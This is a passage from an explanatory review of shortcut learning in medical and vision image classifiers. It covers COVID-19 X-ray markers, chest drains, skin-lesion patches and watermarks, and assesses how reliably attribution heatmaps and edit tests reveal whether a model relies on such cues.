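This is the closest Zech comes to showing that a disease classifier used a marker. But he chose the pictures, the cells are coarse, and he didn't edit out the label or the marker. He also couldn't measure how informative the label was, because the NIH data don't record which X-rays came from portable machines. The cue works differently from the hospital token, too. Doctors everywhere use portable machines for very sick patients, so a network that relied on the label or on other signs of a portable machine might do well at a new hospital without finding pneumonia in the lungs.

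### COVID-19 classifiers and two separate sources

In 2020, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported excellent results. They usually took the COVID-19 images from one source and the rest from another. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, three of its researchers suspected that this would encourage shortcuts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in revised form in 2021.

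The researchers trained networks on two datasets. Dataset I follows the common approach. For Dataset II, they tried to make the sources more alike by taking all the X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

| | Dataset I | Dataset II |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 source | 408 X-rays from journal articles and websites, 312 of them with COVID-19 | 1,596 X-rays from several hospitals in the region |
| Other source | 112,120 X-rays from the NIH | 96,270 X-rays from one hospital |
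| AUC on held-out pictures from the same dataset | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| AUC on the other dataset | 0.76 | 0.70 |

In Dataset II, every positive picture comes from one source and every negative picture from the other, so p and q are both 1 and the formula gives an AUC of 1 for a predictor that uses only the source. In Dataset I, the 96 pictures without COVID-19 in the first source lower the AUC by less than 0.001. A network could therefore reach an almost perfect score without learning anything about COVID-19.

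Both networks did far worse on the other dataset. The AUC of the network trained on Dataset I fell from 0.992 to 0.76, losing about 47% of its margin above chance (0.5). The AUC of the one trained on Dataset II fell from 0.995 to 0.70, losing about 60% of that margin. Differences in labeling, rather than shortcuts, could explain the drop, because journals tend to print clear cases, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests and include patients whose lungs may look normal. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. A network trained on Dataset II with these stricter labels scored 0.973 on held-out X-rays from Valencia but only 0.74 on Dataset I, so most of the gap remained. Simpler networks and a different way of setting up the labels didn't close it either.

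### What the heatmaps and generated pictures added

The researchers made heatmaps with *Expected Gradients*, a version of Integrated Gradients that compares a picture with many reference pictures instead of a single baseline. The references were training pictures without COVID-19. With these references, a black pixel can get a nonzero score, which is impossible with a black baseline. For example, if a model's output is twice a pixel's brightness, and the pixel is 0 (black) in the picture but 0.2 and 0.6 in two references, the average difference is −0.4 and the pixel's score is −0.8. But if the pixel were 0.4 in the picture, the same as the average of the references, its score would be 0 even though the model uses it.

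The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, arrows added by journals, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use these areas to assess COVID-19. To see how often the heatmaps highlighted markers, the researchers sorted a random sample of 100 images from each dataset by hand, which helps avoid picking only striking examples. In a separate test, replacing the 10% of pixels with the largest attribution scores changed the classifier's output more than replacing the same number at random.

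DeGrave and colleagues partly expected the markers because they knew of the work by Zech and colleagues, so they also used a method that didn't depend on attribution. They trained two image-generating networks, one to turn X-rays without COVID-19 into X-rays that looked like those from the COVID-19 source, and the other to do the reverse. Two other networks judged whether the results looked real. The training also required that converting an X-ray and then converting it back return the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

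The generators made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist might expect, but they also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the altered pictures to the opposite class. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that the classifiers must therefore have used the features the generators changed.

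The generators learned how the two sources differ and changed several things at once, so a switched answer doesn't show which change caused it. A classifier that responded only to the lungs could have switched its answer because the lungs changed, even if the picture also gained a new marker. The generated pictures are good evidence that the markers were informative, but to show that the classifiers relied on them, the researchers had to change the markers alone.

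### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

The researchers swapped the markers between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. They measured the effect in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability of COVID-19 divided by the probability of its absence. Zero log odds means a 50% probability of COVID-19, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For comparison, they made 1,000 random swaps of same-sized patches.

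The heatmaps also led to a second experiment. They highlighted the patient's shoulders in X-rays of patients with COVID-19, where the shoulders tended to be at the top edge, but not in the other X-rays, where they were slightly lower. The researchers therefore moved the shoulders in an X-ray of a patient without COVID-19 up to the top corners. In the table, the percentages are calculated from the log odds, and the last column from the reported p-values.

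| Edit | Log odds before and after | Probability of COVID-19 before and after | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 picture receives the other picture's marker | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Picture without COVID-19 receives the COVID-19 picture's marker | −13.86 → −0.01 | 0.0001% → 49.8% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 → −4.77 | 0.001% → 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

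(DeGrave and colleagues give the last change as 6.57, though the scores printed beside the pictures differ by 6.47.)

A small laterality marker raised the classifier's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost one in two, which is direct evidence that the classifier relied on the marker. The pneumonia study lacks such evidence. The classifier also used other features, since the COVID-19 image still scored 98.8% after losing its marker. At a threshold of 50%, neither swap would have changed the classification. With a lower threshold, which might make sense for a rare condition, the second swap would have produced a false alarm.

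Each of these effect sizes comes from a single image or pair of images, as in the copyright-tag case. The random patches are a helpful addition because they show that pasting a patch of that size rarely has such a large effect. But most random patches contain soft tissue or dark background, while a marker is a bright letter with sharp edges. Swapping markers between two images from the *same* source would have been a better comparison. If the swap had little effect, the classifier must have responded to the marker style that goes with each source, whereas if it had a large effect, the classifier may simply have been sensitive to any new lettering.

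The shoulder experiment is a better example of a discovery from a heatmap than the printed label, because people might suspect a label on sight but probably not the height of the shoulders. The researchers got the idea from the heatmaps, and moving the shoulders in an edited image supported it. The new heatmap highlighted the moved shoulders too.

### Can a test at another hospital miss a shortcut?

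DeGrave and colleagues warn that even the AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 may partly reflect shortcuts, if the two datasets share them. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks worked well on both datasets. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore use either feature on new images.

Whether this would help depends on how the feature correlates with COVID-19 in each dataset, and the paper's counts are informative about that. The formula (p + q)/2 works for any yes-or-no cue, where p is the share of positive images that have the cue and q is the share of negative images that don't. Figures for each whole COVID-19 source can serve as approximate figures for the positives.

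Men made up 64% of the patients in Dataset I's COVID-19 source and 57% in its other source. In Dataset II, the figures were 57% and 49%. A classifier that used only the patient's sex would therefore have an AUC of about 0.54 on either dataset. Using sex would help only slightly at a new hospital.

Relying on beam direction would have hurt a network's performance on the other dataset. In Dataset I, the beam entered from the front in 26% of the images from the COVID-19 source and 40% of the others, so a network could learn to treat this view as evidence against COVID-19. In Dataset II, the pattern was reversed, with 58% and 5%. A network that applied the rule from one dataset to the other would rank more pairs wrongly than correctly.

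Shoulder position is a more promising candidate for a shared shortcut, because DeGrave and colleagues averaged the images from each source and found a similar difference in both datasets. They didn't measure how much it contributed to the results on the other dataset. Their general warning is sound, but their conclusion that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19 is an estimate. The network trained on Dataset I kept slightly more than half of its above-chance AUC on the other dataset, so the conclusion holds for that network only if shared shortcuts produced some of the performance it kept.

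### Chest drains

Some medically meaningful cues are still the wrong ones for a classifier to use. In a *pneumothorax*, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly collapses. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Zech and colleagues point out that chest drains appear in many of the NIH X-rays labeled pneumothorax, so a network might learn to detect the drain, which is usually much easier to see than the trapped air.

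A chest drain is strong evidence that a pneumothorax has already been diagnosed. A classifier is most useful before diagnosis, for instance in an emergency department, when the patient has no drain yet. Suppose 80% of X-rays with a pneumothorax show a drain, compared with 2% of X-rays without a pneumothorax. A classifier that detects only drains would miss every untreated pneumothorax but still have an AUC of (0.80 + 0.98)/2, or 0.89.

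Testing on data from another hospital wouldn't necessarily reveal that a network relies on chest drains, because doctors elsewhere use them too. A heatmap could also mislead. Heat on a metal token in the corner is easy to recognize as a mistake, but a drain lies inside the chest, close to the trapped air, and on a 7 by 7 grid both may fall in the same cell. It would be more useful to compare how often the network detects pneumothorax in patients with and without a drain. Zech and colleagues mention the drain as a risk but do not test a pneumothorax classifier for it.

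### Covering the lungs

If a network detects COVID-19 from the lungs, covering them should ruin its performance. Haynes and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, according to *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026), a study of similar problems in medical speech recordings. It reports that covering the lungs did not affect the performance of certain networks that the team had pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on COVID-19 images.

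The meaning of this result depends on whether the researchers covered the lungs in the training pictures or only in the test pictures, which Jouaiti and Ma don't mention. If the researchers covered the lungs only in the test pictures, the networks didn't need them to reach their answers. If they covered the lungs in the training pictures too, the result shows only that the rest of the picture is informative, as with the black boxes over skin lesions. The outline of the cover may also reveal the size and shape of the lungs. In either case, the experiment wouldn't identify the cue, which could be a marker, the patient's position or something about the whole picture.

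Some later work has looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one kind of difference between pictures with and without COVID-19. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still lists patient positioning and text annotations as typical shortcuts, and offers software to check large collections for such problems.

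These checks can show that a cue is informative, but not whether a particular model relies on it. Published tests that swap markers on the chest X-ray models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The networks that Zech and DeGrave tested were small by current standards and used downsized images. Zech and colleagues suspected that losing fine detail in the lungs made their networks rely more on other cues. A model that works at full resolution might rely less on the marker, though it could also detect the marker more easily.

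## How was reliance confirmed, and can these cases serve as ground truth?

In the tests with swapped COVID-19 markers and inked moles, researchers changed the cue in the image and kept the trained model fixed. Much of the other evidence came from counting cues, testing at other hospitals or training new networks, and it supports narrower conclusions. This difference also matters for grading attribution methods, which requires a known answer, or *ground truth*. A shortcut provides one only if someone has measured how much the model relied on it.

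### Counts, other hospitals and retraining

Counting how often a cue appears in each class shows whether the cue is informative, but not whether the model relies on it. The count is still useful because a cue that is equally common in every class does little to help a model tell the classes apart.

A fall in performance on an external test set shows that something failed to transfer, but doesn't identify what. Zech and colleagues compared pneumonia networks' AUC on X-rays from their own hospitals with their AUC on X-rays from elsewhere. In three of five comparisons, the AUC was significantly lower elsewhere. The result could depend on which external hospital was used, since the network trained at the NIH did significantly worse at Mount Sinai but not in Indiana, which had few pneumonia cases.

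The predicted probabilities transferred even less well. The slope relating actual pneumonia rates to predicted ones, ideally 1, ranged from 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH X-rays to 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai X-rays. These slopes could arise without a shortcut, because pneumonia was almost thirty times as common at Mount Sinai. Even a network that used only the lungs could have given probabilities that were far too high at NIH after training at Mount Sinai, or far too low in the reverse case.

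Retraining on balanced data gives better evidence of why a network relied on a cue. If the cue no longer predicts the label and the retrained network doesn't respond to it, the original network probably learned to use the cue because it was associated with the label. But the retrained network is a different model, so the result doesn't show how much the original relied on the cue in any particular picture.

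Balancing one variable can also change how useful others are for prediction. In the collections with unequal pneumonia rates, Zech and colleagues matched the rates for men and women, but they don't report matching age. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than the NIH's, so when most pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, signs of age in the X-ray would have helped to predict pneumonia, even for a network that couldn't recognise a hospital. Zech and colleagues say their main limitation is that they could not fully assess what else contributed to the differences between hospitals.

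### Removal, insertion and sham edits

Editing the cue in a picture measures reliance directly. The *edit effect* is the model's score with the cue minus its score without it:

edit effect = f(picture with cue) − f(picture without cue)

A positive effect means that the cue raises the score.

The edit may also affect the score for reasons unrelated to the cue. A *sham edit* measures this by making a change of the same kind and size elsewhere in the picture. For a removal test, this means painting over another patch and leaving the cue in place. The corrected effect is the edit effect minus the sham effect.

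In an example with invented numbers, a detector gives a tagged horse photograph a score of 2.0. Covering the tag with a grey patch lowers the score to 0.5, so the edit effect is 1.5. Putting the same patch in the opposite corner, with the tag untouched, lowers the score to 1.6, so the sham effect is 0.4. The corrected effect is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. More than a quarter of the apparent effect came from the patch itself.

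One sham edit isn't enough, because the opposite corner might contain a hoof, and editing that could also change the score. Repeating the sham edit in many places would show how often it has as large an effect as the real edit. In an insertion test, adding a different word in the same corner would also show whether other lettering has the same effect as the copyright tag.

The scores should be either the model's outputs before they are converted to probabilities, or log odds, because a small change in a probability near 100% can be a large change in the odds. For example, a fall from 99.9% to 99% cuts the odds from 999:1 to 99:1.

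Removing a cue tests whether the model needed it in that picture, while inserting one tests whether it is enough to change the output when added to that background. The two tests can give different results for the same model. If a detector outputs "horse" when it finds either a tag or a hurdle, removing the tag from a photograph with both changes nothing, but adding a tag to a photograph with neither changes the output. If a detector needs both a tag and grass, removing the tag from a meadow scene changes the output, but adding one to a street scene does nothing. A convincing study uses both tests on many pictures with varied backgrounds.

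Researchers can also keep the cue and erase everything else. If a trained model still classifies a tag on a blank background as "horse", the tag alone is enough to produce that prediction. But a nearly blank image is unlike anything in the training data, so a different prediction is weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on the tag. Training a new network on these reduced images shows only that the cue is informative, as with the black boxes over skin lesions.

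### How an edit can move the score by itself

Covering a cue with a grey rectangle adds four sharp edges that were not in the photograph, and image networks respond strongly to edges. The rectangle may also resemble something the network learned to use. Either problem can exaggerate or hide the cue's effect.

Suppose that ten ruler marks each add 0.1 to a melanoma score. A researcher covers the ruler with a black rectangle, which removes 1.0. But the network responds to the rectangle's long dark edges as it would to the border of a lesion, which adds 0.6, so the score falls by only 0.4. Placing the same rectangle on clear skin, with the ruler still visible, raises the score by 0.6. Measured as a drop in the score, this sham effect is −0.6. The corrected effect is 0.4 − (−0.6) = 1.0, which is the ruler's true contribution. The correction is exact here because the rectangle has the same effect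 in both places, which may not be true in a real picture.

The strips that software added above and below aeroplane photographs are an example of this problem. When Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the strips with a single colour, the network reacted strongly to the line where two plain areas met. In two printed examples, sky-blue strips slightly raised the aeroplane score, although the blue didn't match the sky in the photograph. Painting the strips a neutral-looking blue to remove the cue would therefore have strengthened it.

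Image-generating software can fill a gap more naturally, but it may also change other things. Researchers can also train the model on pictures with random patches painted over, so that the patches are no longer unusual, but this produces a new model and so has the same drawback as any other retraining.

### Comparing pictures that have the same label

Some cues, such as a patient's age, affect the whole picture, so nobody can paint them out. A *conditional dependence test* needs no edits because it checks whether the model's scores still vary with the cue among pictures that have the same label.

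Without a fixed label, the test would have the same problem as the Stanford ruler story, where an accurate classifier would score lesions with rulers higher whether or not it used the rulers. Writing X for the cue, Y for the true label and Ŷ for the model's output, the test looks for

P(Ŷ | X, Y) ≠ P(Ŷ | Y)

In words, knowing about the cue still helps to predict the output when the label is already known.

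Reimers, Penzel and colleagues applied this to skin-lesion classifiers in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features and bias* (2021). They ran three versions of the test and counted a feature as used if at least two indicated that it was. The simplest, partial correlation, subtracts the class average from both the feature and the score, then measures how much of the remaining variation in the score the feature explains.

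Suppose four benign moles score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and only the first two have a ruler. The average score is 0.3, so the differences from it are 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. If a ruler counts as 1 and no ruler as 0, the average is 0.5 and the differences are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The ruler then explains two thirds of the variation in the scores. To test whether such a figure could arise by chance, Reimers and colleagues shuffled the values a thousand times and required the real figure to beat 99% of the shuffled ones. With only four moles, a third of all shuffles would match the real figure, so this result would fail the test.

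Partial correlation detects only linear relationships, while the other two tests can also detect nonlinear ones. One checks whether a decision tree can predict one variable from the other. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion checks whether pictures that are similar in the feature also have similar scores.

The researchers first tried four features that should be almost useless, such as the angle of the lesion in the frame. They report that the majority vote flagged these in 2 of 92 checks, both times for a picture's position in the ISIC archive. Their table of results seems to contain a third case, for a symmetry measure along a random axis. This is a low rate of false alarms, and the archive position may not be a false alarm, because pictures from the same source have consecutive numbers and a classifier could be responding to the source's camera.

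For the features of interest, the results were:

| Feature | Classifiers that used it |
|---|---|
| Coloured patches beside the lesion | 22 of 23 |
| Patient's age | 20 of 23 |
| Skin colour | 14 of 23 |
| Number of colours in the lesion | 6 of 23 |
| Patient's sex | 4 of 23 |

Eight of the 23 are the scores that one group of networks gave to eight diagnoses, and the other fifteen come from three network designs with different ways of combining results, so they are not 23 separate networks. It is still striking that 22 of them showed a dependence on the patches, which appear only beside benign lesions in the ISIC archive. The linear test alone found a dependence in 15 of the 23.

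Holding the label fixed doesn't control for other features that vary with the one being tested. The method assumes that the tested feature is independent of the picture's other features, but Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that real features overlap. The patches come from a study of moles in children, so they are correlated with young skin and that study's equipment. This confound is reduced because more than 9,000 of the 10,000 test pictures came from the same study. But patients with and without patches could still have differed in other ways, and only editing the patches in or out of the pictures would settle whether the model relies on them.

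The test can also miss an effect. If a cue raises one picture's score from 0.3 to 0.7 and lowers another's from 0.7 to 0.3, the overall distribution stays the same. And a positive result doesn't mean the cue pushes the score towards a particular diagnosis. The Hilbert-Schmidt test was positive 20 times for the number of structures inside a lesion, while the linear test was positive only 4 times. Reimers and colleagues suggest that many structures make a lesion harder to classify without making any one diagnosis more likely.

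### Which tests did the published cases use?

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the horse tag and the aeroplane strips. Winkler and colleagues tested the ink, Reimers and colleagues tested the coloured patches, and Zech and colleagues tested the hospital cue in pneumonia X-rays. The scale bars and the COVID-19 marker come from separate studies. A dash means no reported test of that kind.

| Test | Horse tag | Aeroplane strips | Ink and scale bars | Coloured patches | Hospital, pneumonia | Marker, COVID-19 |
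|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count by class | About 20% of horse pictures | – | – | Only beside benign lesions | Pneumonia in 34.2% and 1.2% of X-rays | – |
| Removal | 2 pictures | All aeroplane test pictures | Ink cropped out, 130 lesions | – | – | 1 picture |
| Insertion | 1 picture | About 4,700 pictures | 130 lesions | – | – | 1 picture |
| Sham edit | – | Other fills in the same place | – | – | – | 1,000 random swaps |
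| Cue alone | – | – | – | – | Predictor that knew only the hospital | – |
| External test set | – | – | – | – | Indiana | The other dataset |
| Balanced retraining | – | – | – | – | Yes, with four unequal collections | – |
| Same-label comparison | Recall with and without the tag | – | – | 22 of 23 classifiers | – | – |

The best editing experiments, on the strips and the ink, have no external test. The X-ray studies do, but they include few or no edits. The horse experiment lacked a sham edit, but the neural network partly made up for this because it still recognised the horse after the tag was removed, which showed that the edit hadn't damaged the image of the horse. But the Fisher vector model used greyscale texture, so a smudge that didn't stop the network from recognising the horse might still have affected the Fisher vector model.

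The recall comparison for the tag is an informal conditional dependence test because it compares horse pictures only with other horse pictures. It has the same weakness as the formal test, as the misleading result for the hurdles showed.

### What does a case need before it can grade attribution methods?

To serve as ground truth, a case needs a mask that outlines the exact pixels the cue covers. Without one, a grader has to judge by eye whether a blurred patch on the heatmap matches the cue. Tags and markers are easy to outline, but the difference between two hospitals is harder because it may include the token, the scanner and the brightness of the whole X-ray.

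It also needs a measurement of reliance for the specific model under test, ideally for each photograph. Suppose the corrected edit effects of a tag in four photographs are 1.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. One method assigns the tag 60%, 35%, 5% and 0% of the heat, and another assigns it 50% every time. The second method would score higher on average heat inside the mask (50% compared with 25%), but only the first distinguishes the photographs where the tag mattered from those where it didn't.

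The effect of even a careful edit is imperfect ground truth. With the detector that accepts either a tag or a hurdle, removing the tag from a picture with both has no effect, but an attribution method that gives half the credit to each is not obviously wrong. A fairer test would measure the effect of removing each cue alone and both together, and leave out pictures where the results disagree.

Pictures without the cue are necessary because a method might highlight the bottom left corner of every picture. Models that ignore the cue are also necessary, because a method should barely highlight the tag when the model doesn't use it. Ideally, such a model has the same design as the one that relies on the cue, so that the same method and settings work on both.

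The horse tag, the most famous case, does poorly by these standards. It has a clear mask and plenty of untagged pictures, but the edits cover only three. The model that uses the tag is a Fisher vector model, whereas the one that ignores it is a neural network. Grad-CAM can't run on the Fisher vector model because it has no convolutional layers.

The aeroplane strips are a better candidate. Software adds them to photographs that aren't square, so their exact position is known, and a researcher can change them without touching the photograph itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues also released the trained network, so others could in principle measure the strips' effect for each picture and try many attribution methods on the same model. They would still have to train a matching network with varied strips and check that it ignored them. The released network also relied on the strips only partly,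 so many of the effects may be small.

The ink pictures have the best design for measuring reliance because they show the same lesions marked and unmarked. But the network tested on them was a commercial product, and methods such as LRP need access to a network's internal values. The COVID-19 marker could become a good case if someone repeated the swap on hundreds of X-rays.

### Why heat in the right place isn't enough

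Checking only whether a heatmap lands on the expected region conflates two properties that Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. *Localization* is how well the heatmap matches a region that people have outlined. *Faithfulness* is whether the regions that the heatmap ranks highest affect the model's output.

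One study tested networks that sort brain scans into three types of tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients in which radiologists had outlined every tumour. One version was trained normally, and the other was also trained to keep its Grad-CAM heatmaps consistent, so that flipping a scan, for instance, would flip the heatmap in the same way. Neither version saw the outlines during training.

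| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with the hottest pixel inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% | Higher |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% | Higher |
| Insertion score | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion score | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Region-removal score | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

The last three rows measure faithfulness. The deletion test erases pixels from hottest to coolest and records the probability of the chosen class along the way. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability should drop sharply early on, which leaves a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from a blank or otherwise altered picture and restores the hottest pixels first. The region-removal test erases whole patches instead of single pixels.

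Both localization measures improved, but one faithfulness score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localization is not evidence of better faithfulness. This is logically correct, but their experiment supports it only modestly. The faithfulness scores varied by about 0.04 to 0.07 depending on how the patients were divided, so the changes could easily be noise. The two versions are also different models. If one network needs only a few pixels to recognise a tumour and the other can recognise it from many different parts of the scan, their deletion scores will differ even if both heatmaps are equally faithful. The scores also depend on what replaces the erased pixels, as in any test that edits the image.

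The result for pituitary tumours is more telling. Both networks classified more than 94% of these tumours correctly, but the hottest pixel was inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of the images. Earlier research had shown that the tumour type in this collection can be predicted without the tumour, from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. The networks may have used those cues, in which case a faithful heatmap would lie mostly outside the tumour and get a low localization score.

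The same mistake is possible with a known shortcut, where the expected region is the tag or marker. If a classifier recognised ten tagged horses entirely by their shape, a method that highlights lettering in any picture would still get ten hits out of ten, although all ten heatmaps would be wrong.

### Did the heatmaps choose their own test?

Researchers found the horse tag with LRP, so using the tag to show that LRP works is partly circular. The case would not be on the list if LRP had missed it.

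The edits independently confirmed that the tag was a real shortcut, but using such cases to compare attribution methods still favors the method that found them. Suppose there are 100 real shortcuts, and methods A and B each detect 60 of them, independently of each other. Researchers use method A to look for shortcuts and confirm all 60 of its finds by editing. On these 60 cases, A detects all 60 and B detects about 36. The two methods are equally good, but A appears far better because the test includes only shortcuts that A found.

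There was a further advantage for LRP in the horse case. Bach and colleagues used their descriptor-replacement test to compare several versions of it on the Fisher vector model, rating each version by the average fall in the score:

A = (1/I) Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾)]

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the picture after i replacements, and I is the total number of replacements. They used the best version for all their later heatmaps. That was sensible, but any rival method would need the same tuning for a fair comparison on this model.

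Circularity is less of a problem for cases that people found without heatmaps. Dermatologists, for example, knew about ink and rulers from their own work. A case found from a heatmap can still be useful if the test is harder than the original discovery. The tag is on the list because LRP highlighted it in some pictures, but LRP could still fail a test of whether the amount of heat on the tag tracks the effect of editing it from one picture to the next.

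Selection is a more serious objection because editing can't fix it. If every method misses a shortcut, there is no case to study. Suppose there are 30 compact, obvious cues and 70 that are harder to see. A method that detects 27 of the first kind and 7 of the second finds 34 of the 100 shortcuts. If researchers publish only those 34, the method's published record will contain 34 successes and no failures.

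The best way to learn what heatmaps miss is to collect cases without them, for example from failures at other hospitals or from conditional dependence tests, and then check how many an attribution method would have revealed. Of the twelve features that Reimers and colleagues tested, only the coloured patches correspond to a region of the picture. Most of the classifiers seemed to use the patient's age, which a heatmap could not have shown as a highlighted patch. These other searches also miss shortcuts, since a conditional dependence test, for example, requires someone to think of the feature first. But they miss different ones, so they give at least some idea of how many the heatmaps overlook.

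### What if a retrained network ignores the cue?

Several of the original models are old or commercial, so researchers who want to use a famous case may have to train a new network on the same data. The new network may not use the cue. If it doesn't, an attribution method should not be credited for highlighting the copyright tag or faulted for leaving it blank.

Carrying a finding over from one classifier to another is risky even when the two are closely related. Across the three network designs, all 6 classifiers for another kind of lesion counted as using skin colour, but only 2 of the 9 melanoma classifiers did. Both had the Inception-v4 design and averaged the scores from altered copies of each picture. A melanoma classifier with the same design that took the highest score instead did not count as using skin colour. These results may exaggerate the difference, because a small change in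 a borderline result can reverse a majority vote.

The remedy is to repeat the edits on every new model before grading any heatmaps. Differences between the models can also help test attribution methods. If ten networks trained on the same pictures rely on a tag to different degrees, a good method should rank them in roughly the same order as the edits do. Some of the ten may not use the tag at all, and these could serve as the comparison models that the original cases mostly lack.

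## Would the heatmap have highlighted the cue anyway?

Most of the original cases lack a comparison model that doesn't use the cue, so a highlighted copyright tag is hard to interpret. Tags, rulers and metal markers are bright or have sharp edges, and an attribution method might score any such structure highly, whatever the model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by training some networks on data where a watermark helped predict the label and others on data where it didn't. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark almost equally in both.

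The team concludes that researchers should re-examine published successes of attribution methods, using the horse photographs as its main example. The result makes a heatmap on its own much weaker evidence. It weakens the horse case less, because edited pictures also supported that case.

### Three ways to distribute a watermark

The experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 pixels square. The researchers made a pale, translucent watermark from a logo and a line of text, and placed it at the top centre of some of the pictures. They prepared three collections:

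- *confounded*, with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats
- *balanced*, with the watermark on half of each
- *no watermark*

They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each collection, using five data splits and five random initializations, and tested every network on all three kinds of picture. The table gives the average AUC.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
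|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks trained on confounded pictures relied on the watermark, because their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label. The three test sets contained the same photographs and differed only in which ones had the watermark, so comparing them works like an insertion test on a whole dataset. The networks had also learned something about the animals, because their AUC of 0.92 on the confounded pictures was higher than the 0.80 that the formula (p + q)/2 gives for a predictor that used only the watermark.

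### Relative importance on the watermark

To measure how much heat fell on the watermark, Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of its pixels by the average importance of all the pixels in the picture:

RIW = [ (1/|W|) Σ_{i ∈ W} aᵢ ] / [ (1/D) Σᵢ aᵢ ]

RIW stands for *relative importance on the watermark*. W is the set of watermark pixels, |W| is their number and D is the number of pixels in the picture. The importance aᵢ is the absolute value of pixel i's attribution score, averaged over the three colour channels. An RIW of 1 means the average watermark pixel is as important as the average pixel in the picture. The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so an RIW of 2 means it receives 24% of the total importance.

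The researchers made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps for both with five methods. Two were versions of LRP. LRP-ε adds a small number to the divisor, and LRP-αβ gives positive and negative contributions weights of 2 and 1. The others were Integrated Gradients, the closely related Gradient SHAP, and Deconvolution, which sends a signal backwards through the network and keeps only its positive part at each step. The table shows the RIW for pictures with the watermark, averaged over cats and dogs.

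| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | Training without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Without the watermark, the same area had an average RIW between 1.0 and 1.2 for every method and every kind of training. So the heatmaps highlighted the watermark even when it was useless for telling cats from dogs, and they highlighted it most strongly for networks trained without it. Putting the watermark in a different place in each picture gave similar results.

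The presence of a watermark in the picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method, while whether the training was confounded or balanced explained at most 3%.

The 3% figure makes the methods look slightly worse than they were, because the calculation pools pictures with and without the watermark. A perfect method might give an RIW of 2 when the network relies on the watermark and the picture has one, and 1 in the other three combinations of training and picture. Its average RIW would then be 1.5 for confounded training and 1 for balanced training, and this difference would explain only a third of the variation, though the real methods were still far below that.

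On average, adding the watermark raised the RIW by 14% to 41% more in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones, with the largest difference for LRP-αβ. The training therefore had a consistent but small effect. Someone with a single heatmap could not tell an RIW of 1.8 from one of 1.7, and would probably suspect a shortcut in both cases.

### An edge filter gives similar scores

For comparison, Clark and colleagues used a *Laplace filter*, a standard edge detector that involves no trained network. It adds the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is zero where all five values are equal. A pixel of 0.9 surrounded by pixels of 0.5 gives 2.0 − 3.6 = −1.6, an absolute value of 1.6.

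With the watermark present, the filter had an average RIW of 1.7, the same as four of the five attribution methods on the balanced networks. Even the picture's brightness, treated as a heatmap, scored 1.4.

Equal averages don't mean the maps match pixel by pixel. But the researchers also computed the pattern that accounts for most of the variation among the heatmaps, and the watermark was clearly visible in it for every method and every kind of training. For Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, this pattern also resembled the edge filter's.

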